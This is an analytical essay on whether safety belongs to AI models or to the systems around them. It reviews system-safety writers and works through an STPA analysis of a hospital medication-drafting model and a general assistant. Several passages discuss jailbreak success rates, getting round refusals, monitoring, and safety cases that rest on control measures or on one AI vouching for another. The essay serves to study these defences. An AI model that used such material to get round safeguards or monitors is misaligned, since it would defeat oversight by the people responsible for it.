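The rod example fits the context argument well, since a rod passes only for a particular application. The conclusion fits less well with the title. If a system that can't fail can't be safe, a model with no standard to fail should be neither safe nor unsafe, yet Manheim calls it unsafe. He may have meant that people should treat it as unsafe until someone shows otherwise, which would be a sensible rule about the burden of proof.

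Several commenters disputed this point. One imagined the same rod in the same car, with and without a safety standard, and argued that the car is equally safe in both cases, though using the rod without a standard would be foolish. Another said that no standard exists for whether a grizzly bear is safe, only information about how bears behave and advice on dealing with them, yet people can still talk sensibly about when a bear is safe. Both were distinguishing H(c, e) from anyone's knowledge of it. Manheim accepted the distinction and offered a longer title, roughly that nobody can claim a system is safe in a specific way unless it makes sense to claim that it is unsafe in that way. He explained that he was objecting to developers who call a model safe without any account of what could go wrong.

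Another commenter in the replies stated the system-safety position almost exactly, writing that, apart from exotic worries about models that develop aims of their own, there are no unsafe models, "only unsafe applications of that model". But the same person valued the Alignment Research Center's tests of GPT-4 for showing that the model was unlikely to fail in certain dangerous ways inside any system that was not already dangerous. That conclusion about a whole class of contexts is drawn from tests of a component, which reading (d) does not allow. The two opinions are consistent only if the first means just that no model is hazardous in every context.

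Another commenter thought Manheim asked too much, arguing that people can recognise some kinds of danger and try to provoke them without a written standard, so a failed attempt to make a model do harm is some evidence that doing so is hard. This seems right, although the evidence covers only the harms the testers thought of. Another said that a builder can break "doesn't collapse" down into the strength of a beam, whereas a system that handles language in general could cause every type of harm. Manheim answered that construction standards cover far more than collapse, including radon and the size of fire exits. He added that having a harder problem doesn't entitle anyone to skip it and call the result safe.

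His revised claim also exposes a gap in the notation, because H(c, e) is neither true nor false until someone has chosen which outcomes count as losses. Feakins and colleagues raise the same difficulty about AI developers' safety arguments, some of which consider only catastrophes, which one influential paper defines as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. They ask whether a badly specified model goal becomes a hazardous event only when the expected damage reaches billions, or when someone could foresee a certain number of deaths, and who should decide.

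## What do safety researchers conclude about foundation models?

None of the researchers who have applied the claim to foundation models thinks that a developer can certify a model as safe for every use. They disagree about how useful it is to test the model alone, and about whether developers should address dangers in the model itself or in the system around it. The four readings of the context argument help clarify these disagreements, because several of the researchers write as if they held a stronger reading than is consistent with their advice.

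### The curse of flexibility

Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology follows Leveson most closely. His *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies seven lessons from her work to AI. It adopts her definition of a hazard and sets the system boundary wide enough to include the people who use a model, the people it affects and the institutions around them. One of his examples is software that predicts crime. Developers can adjust its model until the predictions pass a statistical test for fairness. But if the police already patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, they will still make more arrests there. If developers then retrain the model on those arrests, the bias returns, and examining the model alone would not reveal it.

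Dobbe turned to general-purpose models in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (February 2025), a brief responding to the *International AI Safety Report*, in which 96 experts survey the risks of general-purpose AI. Dobbe (2025) objects that the report defines a system as one or more models combined with other parts, such as an interface or content filters, and describes safety mainly as avoiding harmful outputs. These definitions leave out the user, so someone who works from them may never consider training requirements, working procedures or a ban. Dobbe also repeats Leveson's complaint that people confuse safety with reliability. He points out that facial recognition does more harm as it becomes more reliable if the people using it want to persecute a group, while aviation weather models can be wrong without causing accidents because crews receive fresh measurements and train for sudden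 changes.

Dobbe's main argument against general-purpose models is what Leveson calls the *curse of flexibility*. The strength of materials limits what an engineer can build in steel, but software has no comparable limit. People keep adding functions until nobody fully understands the design, and when problems appear they add more code instead of finding the cause. Leveson, whom Dobbe quotes on this, thinks the worst problems come from software whose purpose and limits nobody has worked out.

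Dobbe calls generative AI "the epitome of the curse of flexibility". Its developers cannot explain how a large model works internally, and other companies build products on it. He compares this to outsourcing, which he blames for most serious software problems because it separates programmers from the people who know the physical and social setting. He sees techniques such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains an existing model towards answers that human raters prefer, as another layer on top of the model. They may make the model more reliable, but that alone does not justify claiming it is safe.

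The argument is strong about requirements, since nobody wrote down what a foundation model should do in a hospital or a port. It is less convincing about layers added to a finished design. The hardware interlock that American regulators demanded for the Therac-25 was such an addition, and a good one. An added filter may be a careless patch or a proper safeguard, depending on whether somebody first worked out which hazard it should prevent.

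Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. He reasons that engineers can set safety goals only for a system in use and then derive the model's requirements from those goals, so a model with no particular use has no requirements to meet. By the same reasoning, "unsafe general-purpose AI" should be meaningless too. But Dobbe also writes that general-purpose AI systems are "in some ways" fundamentally unsafe, and three years earlier he called large language models "unsafe by design".

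His 2025 answer is consistent with the claim if it is about systems. He explains that making a system more general pushes it into more complex domains, which have their own sources of hazard. That is a prediction about where people will use these models. His 2022 phrase is harder to reconcile with the claim, because he based it on the models' complexity, their flexibility and the difficulty of imposing safety requirements on them, which are mostly properties of the component. Inferring danger from them means rejecting reading (d), on which a component's properties are no evidence about hazard.

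Dobbe does write that without a context "we cannot make any claims on safety", which sounds like (d). He is consistent if he means only that nobody can declare a model safe without a context, which is reading (c). His practical advice also requires (c). He suggests that for many safety-critical uses engineers build simpler models or choose another solution altogether, which ranks kinds of component before anyone has specified the particular context. He gives no test for when a model is too general. He also admits, in the 2022 chapter, that the flexibility of AI makes Leveson's methods difficult to apply, though he hopes they will at least help people see when not to use AI.

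### Misuse and the missing context

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion about misuse in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). Their first example is phishing, in which an email tricks its reader into opening a malicious attachment or visiting a malicious web page. In their small tests, language models wrote persuasive phishing emails tailored to individuals from public information. But the email itself may say only that a project deadline is close and that the reader should follow a link. The malicious content is on the linked page, which the attacker has no reason to show the model. To be sure that a model never wrote a phishing email, a developer would have to make it refuse to write any emails.

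Better training doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a marketer and a fraudster send the same request. Because the input is the same, the model refuses each of them with the same probability p. It wrongly refuses the marketer with probability p and wrongly helps the fraudster with probability 1 − p, so the two error rates add up to 1 whatever the value of p. This is the reasoning behind reading (c), with the model in the position of the inspector who saw only Ariane's inertial unit.

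Their other two examples rely more on facts about the world. They argued that the information a bioterrorist needs was already on the internet, and that the hard parts were getting materials, growing cells and spreading the result. AI might help with those steps, but most of the questions would be about synthetic biology in general, so guaranteeing that a model never helped would require it to refuse all bioengineering questions. On disinformation, they cited research that found true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false ones did. A propagandist could therefore ask a truthful model for accurate news summaries and add the misleading framing himself.

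Narayanan and Kapoor make exceptions for content that is wrong whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children, and say developers should train models to refuse to produce it. They put memorised copyrighted text in the same category. They originally included intimate images of people who had not consented, until a reader on Twitter pointed out that a model can't tell whether the person consented. They then corrected the essay and called such images an excellent example of their rule, because a model can only refuse them by refusing all intimate images. They added that many developers reasonably do this, since refusing nudes sacrifices much less than refusing emails. The copy on their newsletter's current website includes this correction and leaves the thesis unchanged.

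The correction concedes more than it seems to. Suppose that N honest people and M malicious people send requests that the model cannot tell apart. Each wrongful refusal does harm r, and each piece of help to a malicious user does harm h. The expected harm is

pNr + (1 − p)Mh.

This is a straight line in p, so the best policy lies at one end of it. The developer should refuse everyone if Mh is greater than Nr, and nobody if it is smaller. With emails, N is enormous and the model should write them. With intimate images, many developers judge that Mh is greater. Detailed help with a nerve agent might be a clearer case for refusal, because few honest people need it and h could be thousands of deaths. The missing context therefore makes refusals inside the model blunt, but not necessarily useless. Whether they are worth having depends on numbers, and nobody knows some of these, such as the number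 of would-be poisoners.

The phishing argument also assumes that the attacker gives the model only one step of the crime. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe a longer chain, in which AI scans social media, writes the email, takes over the account, copies out the information and hides the traces. A model that carried out every step would have the theft in its own record of its actions. An attacker could get round that by dividing the work between accounts, or by claiming to have permission to test a client's defences, but this would take extra effort. So the argument is weaker for models that act over many steps than for those that write one email.

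Since the model usually lacks the context, Narayanan and Kapoor want most defences against misuse to be where the attack arrives. For phishing, these are email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses, which work whoever wrote the email. They also favour monitoring by the model's host, because an analyst reviewing hundreds of queries from one account has far more evidence than a model judging a single request. They want red teams, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, to find out what new abilities it gives attackers, in time for others to prepare. Red teams needn't ask whether people can misuse the model, since the answer is always yes. Narayanan and Kapoor think outsiders should lead this work, because a developer that discovered its model was good at hacking might have no way to prevent that use, and would have to admit to releasing the model knowingly.

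They write that people have to specify a context "before we can even meaningfully ask an AI safety question", which taken literally is at least as strong as (d). This last proposal conflicts with that reading, because a red team that warns of an ability to automate cyberattacks has learned something about hazard before anyone has chosen a target. Their advice fits (c), together with the observation that refusals work badly when context is missing. They say the thesis applies less strongly to bias, accidents and attacks that hide instructions in a model's input. They also think it makes sense to study models to address people's overreliance on flawed legal or medical advice.

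Others have accepted the diagnosis and tried to supply the context. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) also argues that one request can be harmless or harmful depending on who sends it. Some safety systems guess at the context from the text of the request, but a user can easily invent a cover story. The paper proposes verifying the user instead, through an institutional affiliation or a bank-style identity check, and letting the model answer a sensitive question only if the user has the right standing. In the arithmetic above, verification separates the N from the M, so that p can differ between them. Verification works only if somebody controls who can reach the model.

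### When it makes sense to change the model

Cullen O'Keefe, who writes about AI and law, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in a May 2024 post called *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. He thought they made several important points and some mistaken ones. He argues that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model, and sometimes on the surrounding system or the setting where people deploy it. Choosing where to intervene takes careful judgment, he says, and blanket statements that rule out either approach don't help.

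The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions and say that aligning models is not useless, so the disagreement is mostly about how often the model is the right place to intervene. O'Keefe also defines his title in terms of where to intervene, which is a separate question from what safety is a property of. The loss of Ariane 5 was a failure in the design of the whole launcher, but a few lines of code to protect one conversion in the inertial unit would probably have prevented it. An engineer can therefore accept that safety is a property of systems and still decide that the easiest fix is inside a component.

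O'Keefe therefore has to deny only (d), not (c). His position also requires that there be some cases in which a change to the model lowers the risk across many contexts, as correcting the Therac program would have done on every machine that relied on software checks. This position is easy to defend because it is modest, but beyond advising care, it gives a developer little guidance about which cases those are.

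In February 2026, Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues published *Position*, a more ambitious proposal for changing models. They distinguish alignment, which depends largely on context and people's preferences, from capability control, which sets hard limits on what a model may do. These limits should hold even when someone deliberately tries to elicit the prohibited behaviour. They sort the methods of capability control into three layers. Developers can control the training data, alter the model's weights or internal representations, and put guardrails around its inputs and outputs after deployment.

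Methods in the first two layers change the component, so part of the phishing argument doesn't apply to them. A model trained to refuse has to recognise a bad request, which it often can't do without the context, but a model that never acquired the ability doesn't need to. Honest users lose the ability too, which in the formula amounts to fixing p at 1 for everyone. This suits abilities that hardly anyone needs for a good purpose, but not an ability like writing emails. Someone must also decide which behaviours to forbid, based on a view of the contexts in which they would do harm. Siddiqui and colleagues argue for a research goal, so their paper gives a reason to want hard limits but doesn't show that developers can build them.

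### Is "safe model" a category error?

Jeffrey Snover states the system-safety view more bluntly than any of these authors. His post *AI Safety Is a Category Error* compares calling a model safe with saying that the number seven is heavier than the number four. He writes that only systems, not components, can be safe or unsafe, and his advice is to stop waiting for safe AI and build safe systems.

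He asks the reader to judge from a hard disk's full specifications whether it is safe. A system that used the disk as the only store for a hospital's patient records would be unsafe, but the same disk would be part of a good system if the data were copied across many such disks in three distant data centres. He makes the same comparison with a model that a company uses only to decide whether a picture shows a hot dog. If the system can output only "HotDog" and "Not HotDog", he says, it doesn't matter how clever the model is. Using the same weights to recommend diagnoses in a rural emergency room with no doctor to check them would be dangerous.

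Both examples show (a), that a component can be hazardous in one context and harmless in another. The hot dog system also illustrates (b), because almost any model would be harmless with its output restricted that narrowly. Neither example shows that it is meaningless to call a component dangerous. The restriction is also only as reliable as the software that enforces it. If a model were skilled at finding software flaws and had some way to exploit them, an engineer would want to know that before relying on the restriction, so the model's capabilities would matter even with only two permitted answers.

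The first step in Snover's method is to understand the component's flaws, and he calls this the hardest step today. A hard disk comes with error rates and an expected time between failures, whereas AI researchers offer "categories of concern, not engineering inputs". He wants them to measure rates, thresholds and failures that others can reproduce, so that engineers can design around them. He is asking for something like the declaration of limitation that the Ariane board wanted from suppliers, and that request makes no sense under (d).

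### Upstream and downstream safety

John McDermid, who wrote that software cannot be safe or unsafe on its own, has since considered how such information might reach the engineers who need it. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) call the traditional analysis of a system in its context of use *downstream* safety. Their example is a humanoid robot used in two places. In a care home it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so engineers would limit the force it can apply. In a factory the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the best protection may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work. Developers of general-purpose models do *upstream* safety when they test a model's abilities before anyone has decided how it will be used.

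| | Downstream safety | Upstream safety |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A system in a described context | A model's abilities, largely without a context |
| Harms | Traditionally physical, sometimes environmental | Also political manipulation, cyberattacks and loss of human control |
| Finding risks | Identify hazards, then trace their causes and effects | Measure levels of ability, then consider the effect on society if nobody checks them |
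| Main controls | Duplicate and varied parts, carefully built critical components | Model improvement after bad test results, filters, monitoring |
| Timing | One main decision before deployment | Repeated decisions, because models change fast and users adapt them |

McDermid and colleagues try to translate the upstream vocabulary into downstream terms. They looked at Google DeepMind's safety framework, which at the time set thresholds for abilities in autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research. In downstream terms, these abilities are neither hazards nor failure modes, since an autonomous model might do something harmless, such as producing pictures of cats. The closest match they find is the "particular risk", a failure with potentially far-reaching consequences, such as an aircraft engine that bursts and cuts power, hydraulic and fuel lines together. The match is imperfect, because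 an engine bursts at a particular moment and a model has its abilities all the time. The theft of a model's weights, another of their examples, fits the term better.

They also show how differently the two fields judge failure rates. Downstream engineers may aim for at most one unsafe failure per million hours of operation. In upstream tests, jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, sometimes succeed tens of per cent of the time. McDermid and colleagues say that whether such a high rate is acceptable depends on the context, which the upstream frameworks mostly leave out.

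The car industry's functional safety standard lets a supplier analyse a *safety element out of context*, meaning a part whose final use is not yet settled. McDermid and colleagues think that testing a foundation model resembles this kind of analysis, which they report is hard even for simple parts. One of them advised on a flat electric motor for cars. A manufacturer might fit one to each wheel, or one to the rear axle and one to each front wheel, or drive only the rear wheels with one motor or two. Covering every layout was more complex than analysing an actual design, though there were only a handful. The analysis would be harder for a language model, because nobody can list all its uses.

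They propose joining the two by starting from general ways AI goes wrong, which they call "deviation classes". One is distributional shift, where conditions in use differ from those in the training data. Downstream analysts would ask what each class could mean in their system. For a self-driving car that moves from France to Germany, they would ask whether the road signs differ, whether matching signs mean the same thing, and whether they are the same size, since size affects how far away the car can detect them. Chemical engineers have long used similar prompts in a method called HAZOP, asking what would happen if each flow were missing, too large, or of the wrong substance. Upstream testers could help by describing their findings in a form downstream analysts can use.

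The proposal depends on (c), because otherwise nobody would need the downstream half. It would be pointless under (d), because the upstream half would have nothing to pass on. McDermid's old formula does not appear in the paper. He and his colleagues conclude that upstream safety is a tributary of downstream safety but also "a river in its own right". People use some general-purpose models directly, without an engineer analysing the particular application, and a failure could affect many industries at once.

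Joining them raises several problems. Engineers can define a deviation for a pump because they know what the flow should be. For a general-purpose model, nobody has settled what the behaviour would deviate from, and McDermid and colleagues concede that their suggestion is speculative at this point. Dobbe describes the same missing requirement, and cooperation between the two communities would not supply it.

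The upstream arguments are also hard to pass on. Some researchers have suggested that developers write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In one proposal, the simplest argument is *inability*, the claim that a model can't cause an unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting. This is a claim about a component in every context, and (c) is a warning against such claims. It may hold for a weak model, but McDermid and colleagues doubt that anyone can argue this strongly without seeing how the model works. The next argument is *control*, the claim that existing measures prevent the outcome even if the model could cause it.

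By August 2025, some developers had begun to rely on safeguards, rather than a lack of dangerous capabilities, to argue that misuse risk was low, according to Zach Stein-Perlman (2025) in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*. This bases the argument more on the system and less on the model, as Leveson would wish, but outsiders could not always check the safeguards. Stein-Perlman complained that Google DeepMind's report contained almost nothing about its safeguards. xAI reported that its models answered none of the harmful requests in its tests by default and 1 per cent under a jailbreak. He doubted this because the model did not refuse direct questions about making sarin, though he allowed that the company might have intended that.

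The most advanced argument in the same proposal relies on a trusted AI adviser to vouch for the model. McDermid and colleagues object that two models trained on the same data probably share the same limitations, so the adviser could miss what the model gets wrong. Ariane 5's standby unit, which ran identical software, failed for the same reason. Engineers do most classical safety analysis by hand, which is impossible at the scale and speed of general-purpose AI. McDermid and colleagues therefore suggest, among other things, using general-purpose AI to search for its own deviation classes, which raises a similar difficulty.

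## How can a foundation model's hazards be analysed, with and without a known use?

STPA, the method in Leveson and Thomas's handbook, starts from what people could lose and works down to the commands that could cause the loss. Analysts first decide which losses to prevent, where the system ends, and which of its states are hazards. They then draw a control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. Next they look at each command in the diagram for ways it could lead to a hazard. Finally they work out why someone or something might give such a command. People, software and machines can all be controllers, so a language model can be one too.

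Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the causes the older methods found and many more, often involving software and no failed part. This is weak evidence that STPA is better, because they developed the method and their handbook cites only workshop presentations for the claim. STPA is still useful here because each step requires specific information, so an analyst can see what is missing.

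### A model that drafts medication instructions

Suppose a hospital uses a foundation model to draft patients' medication instructions. A doctor signs the prescription, and the model reads the patient's record and writes a sheet in plain language saying what to take, how much and when. A pharmacist approves the sheet. The patient gets a printed copy to take home and can also see the instructions in an online account until the hospital replaces them. One patient takes methotrexate once a week for rheumatoid arthritis, and the same dose taken every day could kill her.

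The people with a stake in the system name the losses. Here, a patient could die or be injured (L1), private medical details could get out (L2), and patients could stop trusting what the hospital tells them (L3). The hazards are states of the whole discharge system that could lead to these losses:

- H1: A patient has instructions that differ from her current prescription (L1, L3).
- H2: A patient is at home without instructions for a medicine she needs (L1).
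- H3: Someone with no right to see a patient's details has access to them (L2, L3).

The list of hazards leaves out "the model writes the wrong dose" because it names a component. Leveson and Thomas keep components out of hazard statements because naming one makes it easy to overlook other causes. An analyst who started from the model's mistakes might never look at the record system or at how the pharmacist works.

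The hospital controls the records, the model's settings and the pharmacist's routine, so all of these belong inside the system boundary. The patient at home is outside it. The analysts assume the worst case, in which she follows the sheet exactly and phones nobody. They then restate each hazard as a constraint that rules it out. H1 becomes "every patient's instructions must match her current prescription". They can add a second constraint in case the first fails, requiring the hospital to detect a mismatch and reach the patient before she comes to harm.

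Hospital managers are at the top of the control structure and set the rules for checking. Below them, the doctor decides the prescription, and the pharmacist approves, edits or rejects the dosing instructions that the model drafts. At the bottom is the process being controlled, the patient's taking of her medicines. Information also travels upwards. The pharmacist sees the drafts and the doctor sees blood tests, but neither the model nor the pharmacist gets information about what happened to last month's patients. Leveson and Thomas say that just drawing the diagram can make such gaps obvious.

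The analysts then go through the commands. Leveson and Thomas list four ways in which a command can be unsafe and say that the list is provably complete. For the model's dosing instructions, they could produce these examples:

| How the command is unsafe | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | The model leaves out a blood thinner that the patient must keep taking | H2 |
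| The controller gives it | The model writes "take daily" when the current prescription is weekly | H1 |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The model writes the sheet before the doctor's last change reaches the record | H1 |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | An instruction stays in the online account after the doctor has stopped the drug | H1 |

Each entry needs a context. "Take one tablet daily" is right for many medicines but dangerous when the current prescription is weekly. Leveson and Thomas similarly note that whether an aircraft's automatic braking command is unsafe depends on whether the aircraft is landing or taking off. They add that engineers would never have put a command in the design if it were always unsafe. The context must be what is actually true, not what the controller believes, because a false belief is a possible cause and belongs in the next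 step.

STPA is a worst-case method, so the analysts list an unsafe command in the table even if a safeguard, such as the pharmacist's check, might catch it. They would want the model to write the correct frequency anyway.

In the last step, the analysts look for causes. Suppose the record has separate boxes for drug, dose and frequency. The doctor leaves the frequency box blank and types "weekly" in a note. The software that prepares the model's input passes only the boxes' contents to it, and the model fills the gap with the most common wording, "once a day". The pharmacist's screen shows the draft but not the prescription. She has approved hundreds of good drafts, and this one reads well, so she approves it too.

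Nothing has broken in this scenario. A test of the model alone might not have revealed the problem, because the model might copy "weekly" correctly every time it received a complete prescription. The analysts would add a constraint that the system must not issue an instruction unless the drug, dose and frequency all match the signed prescription, and must send the case back to the doctor if any of them is missing. An ordinary program could enforce this by comparing the boxes. The analysts would also consider cases where the instruction is right but never takes effect, for example because the printer cuts off the last line.

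### The same model as an assistant for any task

Now suppose that a developer offers the same model to the public as an assistant for any task.

| Step | Hospital drafting tool | Assistant for any task |
|---|---|---|
| Losses | Patients and staff can name them | General ones such as death or a leak, with most of the people affected unknown |
| Hazards | Instructions differ from the prescription | No particular system whose states anyone could describe |
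| Control structure | Managers, doctor, pharmacist, model, patient | Developer, model, user, and nothing known below the user |
| Unsafe commands | "Daily" when the prescription is weekly | The model gives an answer, but the context and the hazard are blank |
| Causes | An empty box and a hidden prescription | Only general ones, such as missing feedback |

"The assistant gives harmful advice" is a poor entry for the hazard row because analysts can't turn it into a usable constraint. Leveson and Thomas warn against using words like "unsafe" in a hazard because they don't specify which state to prevent, and "harmful" has the same fault. The assistant might say "Take one tablet daily" to a patient, a novelist or a pharmacist who is testing it, so the wording alone doesn't show whether the advice is harmful.

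Leveson and Thomas do allow an analysis to start with gaps. They require only one controller, one command and one controlled process, and they recommend starting before the design is settled. So the developer could choose a likely task, such as answering questions about medicines, and analyse that. This would be worth doing, and would probably reproduce many of the hospital's findings. But the developer would be analysing an assumed use, and would learn little about other tasks.

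The remark that engineers would never include a command that was always unsafe also applies less well to foundation models. Engineers chose to give the aircraft a braking command, but a model may have latent capabilities that nobody chose to give it, so the existence of such a capability is no evidence that it has a good use.

### The model as the thing under control

In the hospital diagram, the model controls the patient's medicine-taking, and the pharmacist controls the model. Such a dual role is normal in STPA. Leveson and Thomas describe aircraft automation as both a controller of the aircraft's physical systems and a controlled process for the flight crew.

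The developer of the general assistant can draw the control structure above the model, but not what is below it. The controllers are the developer's staff, the filtering software and the company that hosts the model. They can train the model to refuse requests, grant or withdraw access to tools, suspend accounts, or publish the model's weights. They get feedback from tests, usage logs and complaints. The model's abilities become part of the state of the controlled process, as speed is part of the state of a car.

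| | Model as controller | Model as controlled process |
|---|---|---|
| What needs control | How a patient takes her medicines | What the model can do, and for whom |
| Example of a hazard | Instructions differ from the prescription | A stranger gets working instructions for a toxic gas |
| Example of an unsafe command | The model writes "daily" when the prescription is weekly | The developer connects the model to the internet when it can break into servers |
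| Information a controller may lack | The frequency of the dose | Abilities that testers have not discovered |

The developer can now fill in all four kinds of unsafe command without knowing what anyone will use the model for. It might fail to filter answers about toxic gases when the model can explain how to make one, or it might publish the weights of such a model. It might suspend an attacker's account too late, or stop monitoring while the model is still working on a long task. The contexts in these entries are the model's abilities and the kinds of access people have to it, which the developer can investigate before there are any customers.

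The model's ability is still only a possible cause here, so analysing dangerous abilities is consistent with Leveson and Thomas's definition of a hazard. In practice, people who accept that definition would examine much the same things as people who think in terms of a model's dangerous abilities.

The second diagram has its own weaknesses. The developer bases its decisions on what it believes the model can do, and those beliefs leave out latent capabilities. In STPA terms, this is a flaw in the controller's process model, as when the software still represents the road as empty. The developer could follow every rule it had written and still connect a dangerous model to the internet. The analysis also misses the methotrexate error, which only the hospital's analysis would find, because no one would want to contain the ability to write "take daily".

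### Three AI systems analysed with STPA

How well does STPA work on real AI systems? Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied it to three. The team chose systems that use different kinds of machine learning and give people different roles:

- An alert under development in the Netherlands uses a linear model to predict late-onset sepsis, a blood infection, in premature babies before doctors suspect it. A clinician makes the final decision.
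- A Canadian project uses reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward, to adjust insulin doses for people with diabetes. The doses go to the patient without a human decision.
- Artists use text-to-image models, which produce pictures from written descriptions, to make storyboards for videos.

The analysis depended on talking to people. For the alert, the lead author had one meeting with the developer and data scientist and otherwise relied on a published paper. For the insulin project, she met two researchers monthly for eight months. For the image models, she conducted eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants.

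Rismani and colleagues found that the four steps carried over, but they had to adapt some. They widened the losses to include patient privacy, a diabetic patient's comfort and independence, and the diversity of the images. They drew boundaries around activities, such as collecting data or using the alert on a ward, because developers said they could control the data and design but had little control over what a model learned. They also had to allow for parts of the system changing roles. The sepsis alert only advises if doctors may ignore it, but it becomes a controller if the hospital requires them to follow it. The medication model could become a controller without any such rule, if pharmacists are too busy to do more than approve its output.

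The step on unsafe commands needed the least change, although whether a command was unsafe often depended more on the social setting than on technical timing. Rismani and colleagues also added a kind of cause that they think analysts of traditional systems don't usually consider. Developers may retrain or update a model, or people may start using it for more things, faster than the safeguards can keep up. In the hospital, someone might start using the drafting tool for children's doses, which nobody had planned for.

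Their best example of what STPA adds is a doctor who misdiagnoses a baby because she trusts a faulty alert too much or misunderstands it. An audit of the alert's accuracy might find nothing wrong, because the mistake comes from an imperfect alert combined with a misunderstanding. Tracing the mistake back through the diagram also helps show whether it began in the data, the model or the way the doctor used it.

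The storyboard case is the most relevant to general-purpose models, because people can use a text-to-image model for nearly anything. Rismani and colleagues decided that a boundary around "use of the demo" was too vague to show whether anyone could control a given hazard. They instead drew it around making and publishing one output, where someone writes the prompt, filters screen it and a person decides whether to publish. This is sensible, but it solves the problem by choosing a use. The study supports applying STPA to products built on foundation models and to the work of developing them, but not to a model with unlimited uses.

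The evidence has other limits. The lead author did the analyses and the other two reviewed them, but nobody analysed the same systems with another method. Some of the listed hazards also break the handbook's rules. One is that the system "creates a model or output that does not meet performance requirements", but Leveson and Thomas tell analysts not to call this kind of departure from a specification a hazard. A model could meet its requirements and still cause harm if the requirements were wrong. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on the analysts' values and assumptions, and suggest that several people do the analysis and compare their lists. None of the three systems was an agent, a model that carries out long tasks by itself.

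### Parts with no fixed use

A supplier that develops a safety element out of context under ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard, writes down assumptions about how the part will be used, what will surround it and which safety requirements it will have to meet. The supplier then shows that the part is adequate if these assumptions hold. A carmaker that buys the part has to check the assumptions against the actual car. If one is false, somebody has to change the part or the car, or show that the difference doesn't matter.

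McDermid and colleagues' example of a flat electric motor shows why even this is hard. If a single motor drives the rear axle and suddenly cuts out, both rear wheels lose drive together. If each rear wheel has its own motor and one cuts out, the other keeps pushing and the car may pull to one side. The supplier must consider the same fault separately for each layout.

Model evaluations, which McDermid and colleagues compare to this kind of analysis, often leave their assumptions unstated. A motor supplier knows that the motor's job is to turn something, and can list the layouts. Someone who measures how often jailbreaks succeed against a model also makes assumptions, such as how many attempts an attacker gets and whether anyone is watching, but these are lost if only the success rate is reported. If the tester wrote them down, a customer could check them the way a carmaker checks a motor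 supplier's.

For the hospital, a useful assumption would be that a person who can see the signed prescription checks every dosing instruction against it before the patient gets the instruction. Anyone who compared this assumption with the pharmacist's screen would have found it was false. But the developer of a general-purpose model would have to think of that assumption, and of a similar one for every other job the model might do.

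The standard for medical software, IEC 62304, starts instead from the manufacturer that uses the software. It lets manufacturers use *software of unknown provenance*, which means generally available software that was not developed for medical devices, or older software without adequate development records. For all but the lowest-risk devices, they must state what they need the software to do and what hardware and software it needs to run. They must also check any published list of its known faults for ones that could contribute to a hazardous situation. And they must record exactly which version they are using.

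A foundation model fits the description well. If the drafting tool counted as a medical device, its manufacturer could easily meet some of these duties, for example by requiring the model to copy the drug, dose and frequency from the signed prescription and testing that it does. The duty to check known faults is harder to meet. An engineer can look up what triggers an ordinary software fault and avoid it, but although a developer may publish how often a model made things up in some test, the hospital can't work out from that which prescriptions will cause trouble. Recording the version only helps if the company that runs the model keeps that version available.

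McDermid and colleagues suggest combining the developer's and the buyer's work in a single safety case with linked parts. One part would contain the evidence about a general-purpose model's abilities and safeguards. A second would argue that the model is good enough for a specific purpose, and a third would cover the wider system, including human oversight. In the hospital, the third part would deal with the pharmacist's screen. If the drafting tool looked up doses in the hospital's own drug database, the second part would justify relying on that lookup. This structure makes clear who has to argue what, but it doesn't make the part about the general-purpose model easier to write.

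### An operational design domain for AI

Developers could limit a model's uses in advance, so that there is something definite to assess. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer then at the security company Trail of Bits, made a proposal of this kind in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023). The paper borrows the idea of an operational design domain from self-driving cars, where the term means the conditions in which a car is designed to drive properly. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow.

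Khlaaf describes the domain of an AI system under five headings: its application, the people involved, the "vector" through which a problem could enter or spread, the protected characteristics of those affected (such as age or race), and the assets at stake. Assessors combine the headings and ask what could go wrong. In one of her examples, a program that classifies skin cancer was trained on data that did not properly represent some groups of people. The trigger is its use on non-white skin, where it may miss a cancer.

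Filling in the headings for the medication tool can reveal new hazards. The application is health care, the people include the patient, the vector is the printed sheet and the protected characteristic is language. Considered together, these make "once a week" look less clear. "Once" means eleven in Spanish, so a patient who reads mostly Spanish could misunderstand a correct instruction.

Khlaaf concludes that without such a description, the risks of general models are "intractable" to evaluate, because there are too many applications and each brings its own risks. She compares this with aviation, where authorities approve a particular design against particular requirements rather than certifying a generic vehicle for every purpose. She wants each intended use assessed separately, even if several share a risk, because its causes and consequences may differ.

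This is an argument, not an experimental result, but her lists give an idea of the scale. She names 17 applications, 16 roles for people, six broad vectors, 19 protected characteristics and seven kinds of asset, which makes 17 × 16 × 6 × 19 × 7, or about 217,000 combinations. Fixing the application leaves about 12,800. Nobody would go through all of these, since most are irrelevant. The hospital's case is manageable because its staff know from their work which combinations matter.

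Even with a full operational design domain, the hospital would know which hazards to rank but would have little basis for saying how likely they were. Khlaaf treats risk as the probability of a hazard combined with its severity, but she leaves estimating probability to future research because the design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns but not what it learns.

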